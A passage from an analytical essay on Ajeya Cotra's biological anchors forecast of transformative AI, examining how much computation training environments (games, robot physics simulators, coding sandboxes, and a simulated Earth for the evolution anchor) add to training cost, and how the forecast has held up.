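2. Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5e10 data points, each an hour of play.
3. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds gives about 2.3e14 seconds of experience.
4. Multiplying by 1e11 FLOP per second gives about 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million.

The line printed in the report has 1e11 where the number of weights should be. That figure would give about 4e26 FLOP and $4 billion, but Cotra's stated total is for 3e9 weights.

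The model would play for 65 billion hours, or more than seven million years. The formula doesn't account for how many different games that requires. A model that spent all those hours on one game would get very good at it but might not learn how to learn another. So a developer with $200 million for computation might still not have enough games, and the $200 million doesn't include the cost of running them.

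### The case for leaving environments out

Cotra addresses both problems in Part 4 of the report, *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*. All the anchors assume that running the environment takes very little computation compared with running the model. Cotra gives several reasons for this assumption.

Text, code, images, audio and video take almost no computation to supply. A computer only has to fetch the next piece of a file, while a large network performs a huge number of operations on each piece. This is the strongest reason for the assumption, and it applies to all of pretraining but less of RL. When a language model simulates a command line or a search engine, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the agent still receives only text, but a large network has to generate it. If that network is as big as the agent, the environment may take about as much computation to run as the agent does.

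Cotra also suggests that some abstract mathematical environments could be very cheap and still rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. AlphaProof is some evidence for this, because it generated a hundred million proofs by training with software that checks them exactly. It is less certain that training in mathematics makes a model capable in other fields, since the gains in the experiments described earlier were often limited to subjects close to the one trained on. Cotra thought such environments would probably be enough to train a transformative model, but was "not confident".

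If training needs a rich simulated world, with complicated physics or other creatures, Cotra believes the model would likely still account for most of the computation, but finds this "less clear". As Cotra understood it, agents that played video games used roughly as much computation as the game engines, the software that runs the games. About half of the computation would then go to the game, so this comparison by itself hardly supports leaving the environment out. But including it would only double the total, which is a small change when the medians of the six anchors span a factor of ten trillion.

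Cotra adds that the agents were still far from perfect play, so a larger model could keep improving in the same game. Suppose an agent and its game each use 1e12 FLOP per second. If developers replace the agent with one that uses 1e16 and keep the game, the game's share of the computation falls from a half to a ten-thousandth. Keeping the game works only if the larger agent can still learn something useful from it, which Ngo doubted in the case of Montezuma's Revenge.

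Cotra saw no reason why the computation needed to run environments would have to grow faster than that needed to run agents. Whether it does depends on what the environments lack. If agents mainly need better opponents, the simulated world can stay as it is, but if they need finer physics, the computation can rise very quickly. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation produces eight times as many cells, and if the time between updates also has to be halved, the computation goes up 16 times.

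The last reason is that the other agents in a simulated world can be copies of the model. If ten copies play together and training uses the experience of all ten, the computation used to run opponents also contributes to training. The copies also share one world, so the computation needed to run it is split ten ways. But using copies doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate the parts of the world that aren't learning agents, such as weather, machines and crops. It also doesn't help much if the agent has to deal with realistic people, who may behave very differently from copies of itself.

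Cotra presents these reasons as judgements, and none of them rests on measurements of what environments cost. One reader, who raised the running cost as an objection to the evolution anchor in particular, found the case unsatisfying because it relied on "likely" and "not confident".

### Years of play in simulated worlds

The assumption matters most for the long-horizon network. Cotra describes one way to train it, in environments similar to the competitive ones that Ngo hoped might produce general intelligence. Copies of the agent compete and cooperate in many rich simulated worlds. Each episode lasts several subjective years, and training increases the total reward an agent collects over an episode.

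The idea is to recreate an arms race that may have happened among our ancestors. A slightly more intelligent person could win more allies and deceive more enemies, which put pressure on everyone else to become more intelligent too. Cotra cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment as a very small version of this, although its agents' skills hardly carried over to new tests.

These episodes would have to run much faster than real time, or training would take too long. Cotra expects the model to run thousands of times per second and to interact with real people for only a tiny part of its training. Most of its experience therefore couldn't come from real workshops or real customers, so somebody would have to simulate what the model would otherwise learn from them.

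Cotra points out that instead of using self-play, a model could work on ordinary problems and get feedback much later. It might spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person would then judge the result. This would need very little simulation.

Cotra also describes a way to save compute that depends on the environment needing little of it. Sometimes an agent acts only at the start, and then the consequences unfold without it. Suppose it spends one day designing an irrigation system and the simulated farm runs for a year. The developer has to run the agent for one day and the farm for 365. If the agent uses 1e16 FLOP per second, a farm that uses only 2.7e13, less than 0.3% as much, will need as much total compute as the agent. If the farm uses far more than that, most of the saving disappears.

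### Adding the running cost

The formula is easy to extend. Let E be the computation spent on the environment for each subjective second of the agent's experience. The cost of training becomes:

training FLOP = (F + E) × H × K × P^α

For a transformative model with an F of 1e16, E makes the following difference:

| E, in FLOP per subjective second | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| 5e11 | Adds 0.005% |
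| 1e15 | Adds 10% |
| 1e16 | Doubles it |
| 1e18 | Multiplies it by 101, or about two orders of magnitude |

Cotra's omission of the environment's computation therefore hardly changes the forecast across a very wide range of environments. An environment that uses about as much computation as Cotra estimates for a whole human brain would add only a tenth to the computation needed to run a human-sized model. The omission starts to matter when simulating the agent's surroundings takes more computation than running the agent.

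Even a hundredfold increase in the computation required might not delay the forecast much. If the amount of computation developers can afford grows 3.6 times a year, it increases a hundredfold in a little under four years. This would take longer if developers couldn't keep raising their spending, and could take decades if growth came only from falling prices. Cotra projected that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes about 17 years.

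The same environment increases training cost by a much larger proportion when the model is smaller. The video game learner has an F of 1e11, so an E of 5e11, which was negligible above, multiplies its training cost by six, from about $230 million to $1.4 billion. An E of 1e15 would raise the cost to more than $2 trillion.

The smaller model does need less experience. If a developer cuts both F and P to a tenth, the number of data points falls to about a sixth, so the environment runs for about a sixth as long. But the compute needed to run the agent falls to about a sixty-third, because each second of experience also takes a tenth as much compute. The environment's share of the total therefore rises.

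Better algorithms can have the same effect. Some improvements let a model learn from less experience, which reduces the compute used by the agent and the environment in equal proportion. Others reduce only the compute needed to run the network. If most progress is of the second kind, an environment that used a negligible share of training compute in 2020 could later use a large share without itself changing.

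H also matters because it determines how long the environment has to run. With the central values and a horizon of one year, the model needs about 650 trillion years of experience. With an E of 1e18, running the environment alone would then take about 2e40 FLOP, which is not far below the evolution anchor.

The extended formula applies only to the four anchors that count experience. The lifetime and evolution anchors start from the total computation done by brains, so their environments need a separate estimate. That estimate is especially important for the evolution anchor, because evolution's environment was an entire planet.

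### When the right environment doesn't exist

An environment can cost nothing to run and still be unavailable because nobody has built it or knows what it should contain. E doesn't capture this because it applies only to environments that already exist. Cotra accounts for availability in Part 4 instead, saying that the probability of having enough computation by a given year should be lowered somewhat because datasets and environments may not be ready by then.

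Suppose there is a 50% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2052 and, if it is, an 80% chance that suitable environments will also exist. The chance of having both is then 40%. Cotra doesn't estimate the second probability, so readers have to decide how much to lower the first.

One critic, who had worked on tests for language models, called this the weakest part of the report. Developers had been lucky with text, because it was plentiful and predicting it was an obvious way to use more computation. The critic thought they could easily get stuck if text turned out not to be enough. Nobody knew which datasets or environments general AI would need, and the only clear upper limit was something like the whole history of life on Earth. The critic wasn't sure that ordinary text contained enough information to teach a model physics, and said researchers had no good way to check.

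A defender of the report replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 trained professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect data. The critic answered that it seems this way because the datasets people already have are the ones that were easy to make. Companies can pay for translated sentences or labelled videos, but they may not know what to order to get data that teaches a model to do original science.

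The defender also pointed out that people become generally intelligent with fairly little data, from ordinary life, books and conversation. But a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while most of Cotra's anchors assume networks that start without that advantage and learn much less efficiently. The argument supports expecting a cheaper kind of AI more than it supports these estimates.

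Cotra's forecast includes a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough. In Part 3, Cotra defines this as the chance that the computation would be too little even with the necessary data and environments. Contrary to another suggestion, it therefore doesn't cover a shortage of environments, and any allowance for one has to be added to it.

The most persuasive defence came from a commenter who agreed that environments could be a major obstacle and that the report should have said more about them, but still found its estimates reasonable. The commenter argued that computation was the scarcer input at the time, and that developers would put their effort into data once computation became plentiful. They had many possible sources, including the growing internet, recordings of researchers at work, and simulated worlds in which agents compete.

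This has turned out roughly right. Developers moved from training on text to RL on problems with checkable answers, and they now pay people to build tasks. The critic was partly right too, since Barber and Denain found that creating tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck. But the shortage became serious only after training on text had made models very capable, much more so than the critic's doubts about physics would suggest.

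Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, takes a similar attitude to the method as a whole in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful. An earlier summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, counts the number of uncertain assumptions against the method's reliability. Both judgments seem fair for environments. The formula is a reasonable guide to how much computation training would take if the right environment existed and was cheap, but it can't be used to determine whether such an environment exists.

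### How the forecast has fared

The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten. The 2052 date now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with predicting that more computation would keep improving AI and that spending on it would soar. It attributes the late date mostly to underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra's forecast implied that developers would use computation about 30% more efficiently each year, but the actual figure was closer to 200%.

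Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly practise making something that doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that, including growth in spending and cheaper chips, the expected improvement was 3.6-fold a year and the actual improvement was 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, the median date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

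Environments play no part in this explanation, which is some evidence that leaving out E was a minor error, at least for the kind of training developers have done so far. It is weak evidence about rich simulated worlds, because the leading models got most of their ability without them.

The retrospective also argues that the shortest horizons are now ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours but are not yet general AI. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's H is the length of the experience behind each data point in training. A model trained mostly to predict the next word, with an H of about one second, can now complete tasks that take a person hours, which if anything supports short-horizon training.

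Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) brings the median estimate for transformative AI forward to 2040 and raises its probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that Cotra now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate the rest of science. That would require a smaller model and shorter horizons, since programming gives quick feedback and a great deal of code already exists. Cotra also gave significant weight to a new anchor based on the computation needed to scale a language model up to roughly the size of a brain.

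Shorter horizons mean fewer seconds to simulate, while a smaller model makes each simulated second a larger share of the training compute. But an environment for programming mostly runs ordinary software, so E needn't be close to 1e18.

Two numbers in the formula also changed. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, so the video game learner should have cost about $20 million. The second change raises cost estimates, because newer research on language models found that data should grow in proportion to the number of weights, which makes α equal to 1. A model 1,000 times larger then needs 1,000 times as much data instead of about 250 times. If the same were true of RL, developers would need many more episodes and probably more tasks.

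By 2022, Cotra had still seen little evidence that training a model to learn long, unfamiliar skills would take less compute than expected. For Cotra, such evidence would be a model that, after training on a number of games, could learn to play a new one decently within a few hours. Translating a sentence after seeing two examples doesn't count, because the model already knows both languages and a bilingual person would understand the request at once. Cotra no longer thought the first transformative models would need to be able to learn long, unfamiliar skills, which removed the main reason for expecting long horizons.

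Cotra has since joined METR. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess was much too conservative, because METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed half the time on tasks of about 12 hours. Cotra now expected that figure to exceed 100 hours by December, on tasks like those in METR's collection. In the same post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2026 and called this much more likely over the next three or five years. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra saw a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's world as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

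Other forecasters expect similar speed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

Cotra's 2026 post also gives a new reason to doubt that training needs very long episodes. Ten people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but a team can split a month-long project into parts, and teams almost always split projects that take years. Perhaps there are few truly year-long tasks, and an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work could sustain a much larger project by giving pieces of it to copies of itself. If so, developers might never have to simulate the multi-year episodes of the 2020 sketch. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because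 people on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

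## What environments cost to run in current training

Cotra supported the assumption that environments need few resources to run with judgements, but several teams have published enough about their hardware to check it. Whether it holds depends on whether we count computation, money or elapsed time. For example, a set of software tests may need very little computation but still leave expensive chips idle for ten minutes.

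### Dota and StarCraft

As Cotra understood it, game-playing agents used roughly as much computation as the games themselves. The best-known agents at the time were OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. Both games ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), where each core follows its own list of instructions. The neural networks ran on accelerators, chips that do thousands of similar calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), but DeepMind used TPUs, which Google designed.

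In June 2018, OpenAI was training OpenAI Five to play Dota on 128,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs (OpenAI, 2018). Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a core needs milliseconds to compute each step of the game, compared with nanoseconds in chess or Go. If a core can do about 1e11 FLOP per second and a GPU of that period about 1e13, the cores had roughly five times the total capacity of the GPUs. This ratio probably overstates the game's share of the computation, because game code leaves much of a core's arithmetic capacity unused.

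Spending is easier to compare. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 30% of the cost of training went on CPUs that ran the games, 30% on GPUs that computed the agent's moves and 30% on GPUs that trained the model on the results, with the rest going on overhead. Computing the moves therefore cost about as much as running the game, as Cotra thought. Running the game cost about half as much as running and training the model combined.

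OpenAI Five received a list of numbers, such as the position and health of each character, rather than images of the screen. Drawing those images for every training game would have taken far more compute: thousands of GPUs, by OpenAI's estimate.

StarCraft needed less compute relative to the model playing it than Dota did. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that DeepMind trained 12 agents at once. For each agent, 16,000 simultaneous matches ran on about 4,200 CPU cores, while the model used 128 TPU cores to choose moves and another 128 to learn. A TPU core of that generation could do roughly 5e13 FLOP per second, so the model had about 30 times as much computing capacity as the game. By this rough measure, "the same ballpark" was accurate for Dota and too pessimistic for StarCraft.

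### Robots and parallel physics

When a robot is trained in simulation, the simulator usually needs more computation than the policy, because the physics is complicated and the policy is small. The simulator calculates which objects are touching and how hard they push on each other, many times for each decision. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, uses 20 physics updates per decision, and *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) gives an example with 10. A BiGym robot runs 7 to 11 times faster than real time on one CPU core, or 4 to 6 times faster if it has cameras and a GPU draws the images.

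Suppose a simulation runs ten times faster than real time on one core that can perform 1e11 FLOP per second. Each simulated second uses a tenth of a second of the core's capacity, or 1e10 FLOP. A policy with a million weights does about two operations per weight for each decision, so at 50 decisions a second it needs 1e8 FLOP per simulated second. The physics therefore takes 100 times as much computation as running the policy. Training usually goes over the same experience several times, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

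Researchers used to speed up simulation by adding CPU cores. OpenAI used almost 30,000 of them to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, as Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) note in *Isaac Gym*. An earlier project trained a robot hand to turn a block in 30 hours, using 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs.

Isaac Gym moved the physics onto the GPU. Thousands of copies of the same robot need the same calculations with different numbers, which suits a GPU, and the data no longer has to move between chips. Makoviychuk and colleagues trained a hand to a similar level on the block task in about an hour on a single GPU.

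Current simulators are faster still. *FALCON-S* (2026), which simulates aircraft flying close to the ground, runs 10,000 steps per second on a 16-core CPU and 19.5 million on a GPU, summed across all copies of the simulation. Training a policy for 150 million steps takes under five minutes. Simulation accounts for less than a tenth of that time even though the policy is small, so physics is no longer the bottleneck here.

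GPU simulators get their speed from running many copies of a simulation at once. Al-Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, timed a simulated humanoid and found that the CPU was faster than the GPU with only one copy. The CPU ran about 1,100 steps per second with one copy and 8,300 with eight, while a GPU with thousands of copies reached hundreds of thousands. One of their GPU simulators became five to nine times faster when they checked only for contact between the feet and the floor, which reduced the possible contacts from 502 to 14 but let the humanoid's arms pass through its body.

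Some recent work suggests that CPUs were less of a problem than the software running on them. *MuJoCoUni* (2026) reports between 290,000 and 1.8 million steps per second with 16 CPU threads, depending on the robot. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, used this software to train a robot in about 109 minutes, compared with 111 to 120 for a system that simulated on the GPU. They got results 3 to 10 times faster than existing systems when they used training methods that let the CPU keep simulating while the GPU learned. Step counts from different papers aren't directly comparable, because one "step" may contain several physics updates.

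The kind of environment being simulated matters even more than the chip. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators on one consumer GPU. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) covers surgical robots and soft materials, and *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) includes digging in loose ground, which it simulates as particles.

| Simulated task | Steps per second, all copies together |
|---|---|
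| Robot arm moving at random (*GPUSimBench*) | 135,000 to 11.1 million |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (*CRESSim-Neo*) | 2.03 million |
| Stack of 27 falling cubes (*GPUSimBench*) | 30 to 481,000 |
| Pushing a soft object (*CRESSim-Neo*) | 8,860 |
| Digging (*Space Robotics Bench*) | About 40 |

At 40 steps per second, the aircraft policy's 150 million training steps would take 43 days. Running more copies of the digging simulation doesn't help, because their combined speed is no higher than that of a single copy. In *CRESSim-Neo*, too, simulation takes up most of the training time once the physics becomes complicated.

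A fast simulator can also be inaccurate. Madrona, the fastest in the falling-cubes test, simulated too little friction in a second test, where a steel ball rolled into the stack. On average, its cubes ended up about two metres from where the real ones did. The other six simulators were off by 2.5 to 5.4 centimetres, and one of them, Isaac Lab, was almost as fast as Madrona.

### One training step for a coding agent

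Most RL on language models involves no physics. When a model learns to fix bugs, the sandbox it works in runs on CPUs, while the model runs on accelerators. *ROSE* (2026) and *RollArt* (2025) describe training steps that go roughly as follows:

1. The training system starts a batch of sandboxes, with several identical copies for each bug. It may first have to download the files for each one.
2. The model writes commands and the sandbox executes them, one at a time, until the model submits its repair.
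3. The sandbox runs the project's tests, which determine the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
5. The system copies the new weights to the accelerators that generate the next batch of attempts.

A rough calculation suggests that the sandbox needs very little computation compared with the model. If the model has 1e11 *active parameters* (the weights it uses for each token, which is a word or piece of a word) and writes 50 tokens a second, it would use 1e13 FLOP per second, at two operations per weight. A CPU core supplies about 1e11 FLOP per second, so a sandbox that keeps one core constantly busy would add 1%. Learning from the tokens takes about three times as much computation as writing them, so the sandbox would use about 0.25% as much computation as the model does for both.

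This is only an illustration, and a smaller model would change the result. For a model with 8 billion weights, one core would add about 12% to the computation used for writing and 3% to the total. Compiling a project that needs dozens of cores could use more computation than the model itself.

The sandbox accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the computation, because a dollar buys much less arithmetic on a CPU than on an accelerator. Suppose an accelerator costs $2 an hour and does 2e14 useful FLOP per second, while a CPU core costs 4 cents an hour. Writing and learning together need 4e13 FLOP for each second of the attempt, which is a fifth of an accelerator's output and costs 40 cents an hour. One core then adds 10% to the cost but only 0.25% to the computation. If each sandbox reserves four cores, they add 40% to the cost, even if they do nothing while the model is writing.

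### Idle accelerators

Elapsed time is a bigger problem than computation or money for many of these systems. In *synchronous* training, the simplest arrangement, the algorithm updates the model only after every attempt in the batch has finished, so one slow attempt delays the whole batch. If 1% of attempts are very slow, a batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one very slow attempt.

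The *rollout*, the stage that produces the attempts, takes up most of the training time. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment that trained a model with 8 billion weights on software bugs, the rollout took 81.8% of the total time even though it had four times as many GPUs as the learning stage. *ThunderSync* (2026) found that the GPUs used for learning were idle for 49.5% of each step while they waited for attempts and scores. It cites earlier work in which the idle share reached 81% and the slowest tenth of requests accounted for up to half of the rollout time.

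These figures include the time the model spends writing, so they don't isolate the time the environment takes. A long chain of reasoning can delay a batch just as much as a slow test can. *RollArt* separates the two better. It found that interaction with the sandboxes lengthened the rollout by up to 21.3%. In the occasional cases when sandboxes timed out, though, the average rollout took 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes accounted for 78% of that time.

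A shortage of CPU cores can also leave accelerators idle while attempts queue. A developer that wants to run 10,000 sandboxes at once, with four cores each, needs 40,000 cores. With only half that many, half the sandboxes have to wait. Even 40,000 cores is less than a third of what OpenAI used for Dota in 2018.

Developers can recover much of the lost time through *asynchronous* training, in which some accelerators keep generating attempts while others learn from finished ones. *GLM-5* (2026), a large Chinese language model with more than 10,000 software engineering environments, was trained this way because synchronous training left GPUs idle so much of the time. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system, which handles each attempt separately instead of waiting for a batch at each stage. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), an asynchronous system that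 used the same GPUs for generating attempts and for learning was about twice as fast as synchronous training, which is roughly what we should expect if accelerators were previously idle half the time.

The disadvantage is that the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself, which *WAR* (2026) gives as a reason to keep improving synchronous training. OpenAI had this problem with Dota, where a game could take up to two hours. At first, the system waited for each game to finish before learning from it, and by then the data was often useless or even harmful. In later small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that learning from data about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes, slowed training significantly.

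Newer methods reduce the harm from old data. *GLM-5* limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. *ThunderSync* avoids old data altogether by starting some of the learning calculations early but updating the weights only when the batch is complete. Its analysis predicts that this could nearly double training speed under ideal conditions. *PEARL* notes that asynchronous training still leaves the learning GPUs idle when attempts arrive more slowly than the GPUs can use them.

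### Tasks that take as long as they take

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months by running many games in parallel. Each game ran at about half its normal speed, so a 45-minute game took about an hour and a half. OpenAI slowed the games down because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

Running copies of an environment in parallel provides more experience, but it doesn't shorten an episode. This matters for the multi-year episodes that Cotra imagined. At ten times real time, about the speed of the BiGym robot, a year-long episode takes more than five weeks. Cotra expected such worlds to run thousands of times faster than real time, which would reduce this to a few hours. Simple worlds can run that fast, but detailed ones may not, because each moment depends on the one before, so extra chips can only speed up the computation within a moment.

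Developers can sometimes train a model on an episode before it ends. OpenAI's final system sent in data after every 34 seconds of play and used the network's prediction of future rewards in place of the rest of the game. The noughts-and-crosses program described earlier does much the same. This works if the model can learn to tell early on how well things are going, but less well if the early signs are misleading, as with a software design that seems fine until the project grows.

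Many waits are outside the developer's control. A program may take 20 minutes to compile, and a live website may limit how many requests it accepts. A person may take a day to answer an email, and bacteria may need a night to grow. Better hardware shortens compile times somewhat but doesn't make bacteria grow faster. All of these waits can involve little computation. If an accelerator waits ten minutes for a test that keeps one CPU core busy, the test uses 6e13 FLOP, while the accelerator could have done 2,000 times as much in that time.

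With enough tasks running at once, asynchronous training can keep the accelerators busy, but the results still arrive late. If a laboratory experiment takes a week and the model gets new weights every ten minutes, the result comes back about 1,000 versions later. The developer can update the model less often, collect a huge number of results for each update, or find a training method that works with very old data.

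### Small models and brain-sized ones

The digging simulation is a useful test of Cotra's assumption because it is so slow. Suppose each step covers a fiftieth of a second and the simulation fully uses a GPU capable of 1e14 FLOP per second. It then runs slightly slower than real time and needs about 1.25e14 FLOP per simulated second. That is more than a million times what the small robot policy uses, and about 12 times what the illustrative language model uses to write. But it is about 1% of the 1e16 FLOP per second that Cotra expected a transformative model to need.

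So the assumption is false for many of today's robot policies, but still reasonable for the much larger models in Cotra's forecast. It already holds for most coding and mathematics environments, if we count only computation.

The environment's share of the computation may never shrink if the environment grows along with the model, for example if developers use a second language model to score attempts or simulate a website, and make it bigger whenever they make the agent bigger. The share may also stay high for physical worlds much more detailed than a patch of loose ground, such as a city or an ecosystem.

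Cotra's formula also can't show how long training takes. Suppose a model needs 1,000 rounds of practice, and each round depends on the results of the one before. If each round takes an hour, training takes about six weeks. If each round includes a week-long experiment, training takes about 19 years, however little computation the experiments need.

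## The evolution anchor and the cost of simulating a world

Cotra's evolution anchor, about 1e41 FLOP, counts only the computation done by animals' nervous systems. It is too low if simulating the planet they lived on would also take a lot of computation.

### Counting the neurons

Cotra multiplies the length of evolutionary history by the computation animals were doing at a typical moment. Almost all animals have neurons, so neurons probably appeared around the time animals split from their closest relatives, about 600 million years ago. This is roughly 2e16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 1e16.

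For the computation at a typical moment, Cotra uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Somewhere between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive today. The species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra assumes that a nematode performs about 1e4 FLOP per second. The calculation goes:

1. 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second each = 1e25 FLOP per second
2. 1e25 FLOP per second × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

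Large brains hardly change the result. Seven billion people, at 1e15 FLOP per second each, together perform 7e24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, and for nearly all of this period there were few people or none.

The figure works as an upper bound if researchers' methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that this much computation, or less, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. She could accept an estimate of 75%, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or lower.

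One of her reasons is that machine learning has already done much better than evolution at some tasks. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with about 1e23 FLOP, which the worms perform in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar would be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution.

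Because GPT-4 learned from human writing, its success shows that developers don't need to repeat evolution, but not that they could repeat it cheaply.

Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor a "soft upper bound". They also distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to evolve intelligence with modern simulators and training methods. Critics of the anchor tend to conflate the two. Nobody could set up an exact copy of Earth's history, though it would contain everything that mattered. A simplified version might be practical to run but could leave out something essential.

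### What the neurons were responding to

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts the neuron count but objects that neurons respond to stimuli from the world around them. A program that learns Go by playing needs a board as well as a neural network. Similarly, a simulation of evolution would have to compute what each animal sees, touches and eats before it could compute what the animal's neurons do.

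If W is the computation needed to simulate the world for one second, the total becomes:

total FLOP = 1e16 × (1e25 + W)

A W of 1e24 adds 10% to the total, while a W of 1e26 multiplies it by 11. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, regarded an extra 10% as within the estimate's precision. In his view, it would be "concerning" if the world took as much compute as the neurons, the estimate would be a mistake if it took ten times as much, and ten billion times as much would be a disaster for the estimate.

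Jennifer Lin made a similar objection in a 2022 review of Cotra's report. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, rerunning evolution would require at least:

- a complex environment that resembles Earth over the course of evolution
- a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution searched
- a way to connect the brains to the environment, such as simulated bodies with senses and limbs, so that selection can act on them

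Lin did not expect the environment to be a technological obstacle, given how good virtual reality already was. She thought running the environment could take up a significant share of the total computation, but didn't estimate how much.

The range of brain designs that a simulation allows is a separate problem from the computation needed to simulate the world. Brains have complicated feedback connections, and their structure changes during an animal's life, whereas a typical neural network in 2020 kept a fixed structure during training. If intelligence depends on a design outside the allowed range, adding detail to the environment will not produce it. But a very wide range could make the search take much longer.

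*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meanderingmoose, argues that there is no reason to count neurons and leave out the rest of the world when estimating evolution's computation. Counting only the brain's computation makes sense when a person learns, because that computation is what improves the brain. But natural selection improves DNA, and an animal's neurons affect selection only by affecting whether it survives and reproduces. The same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather.

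This argument identifies a gap, since simple organisms solve difficult problems without neurons. An immune system, for instance, has to recognise microbes it has never encountered. But a process can matter to evolution without needing a detailed simulation. A simulation could represent the heart's pumping with a single number for how much oxygen reaches the muscles. The objection shows that the rest of the organism belongs in the calculation, but it doesn't establish how much computation that would add.

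### From one Minecraft world to every atom

Attempts to put a number on the missing world, or on everything evolution did, range from 5e27 to 1e60 FLOP.

The smallest estimate is based on the video game Minecraft. Sempere adds up the speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card and gets about 5e11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply this by 1e16 seconds to get 5e27 FLOP. Simulating the neurons would take 20 trillion times as much computation.

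For a more realistic planet, they use a simulation of the atmosphere that ran on Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer with a peak speed of about 4.1e13 FLOP per second. Over 1e16 seconds, that comes to about 4e29 FLOP. Sempere mentions a much larger weather computer, which runs at 6e16 FLOP per second and has a price of £1.2 billion. Over the same period it would use 6e32 FLOP, still less than a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor.

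These figures assume one world that runs in real time, but Ahuja and Schmidt point out that a simulation can run faster. The Earth Simulator took 25 minutes and about 4e16 FLOP to simulate a day of weather. Each simulated second therefore took about 5e11 FLOP, and at that rate all of evolutionary history would take 5e27 FLOP, the same as for Minecraft.

More importantly, neither figure measures how much detail a simulation needs to produce intelligence. The Minecraft hardware serves one player and draws only what is near that player, while the weather model contains no animals, plants or soil. Adding detail can increase the computation enormously. Suppose we shrink the weather model's cells from 10 kilometres wide to 10 metres and shorten the time between updates in proportion. The computation rises by a factor of 1,000 for each of the three dimensions of space and another 1,000 for time,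 or 1e12 in all. The total is then 5e39, or 5% of the evolution anchor. With cells one metre wide, it is 5e43, or 500 times the anchor.

Erdil, whose work on selection effects came up earlier, avoids the question of detail by starting from energy. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps:

1. Earth takes in about 4e24 joules a year from the sun and radiates about as much back into space.
2. By a law of physics called *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, the minimum is 3e-23 joules, so Earth's energy could pay for about 1e47 erasures a year.
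3. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which lowers the figure by two or three orders of magnitude.
4. Real physical systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit, which lowers it by another four or five.
5. Evolution didn't use most of the energy, which lowers it by two or three.
6. Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin instead of 3, which lowers it by two.

Erdil arrives at 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. The deductions add up to 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so by the same reasoning the total could be from 1e43 to 1e46.

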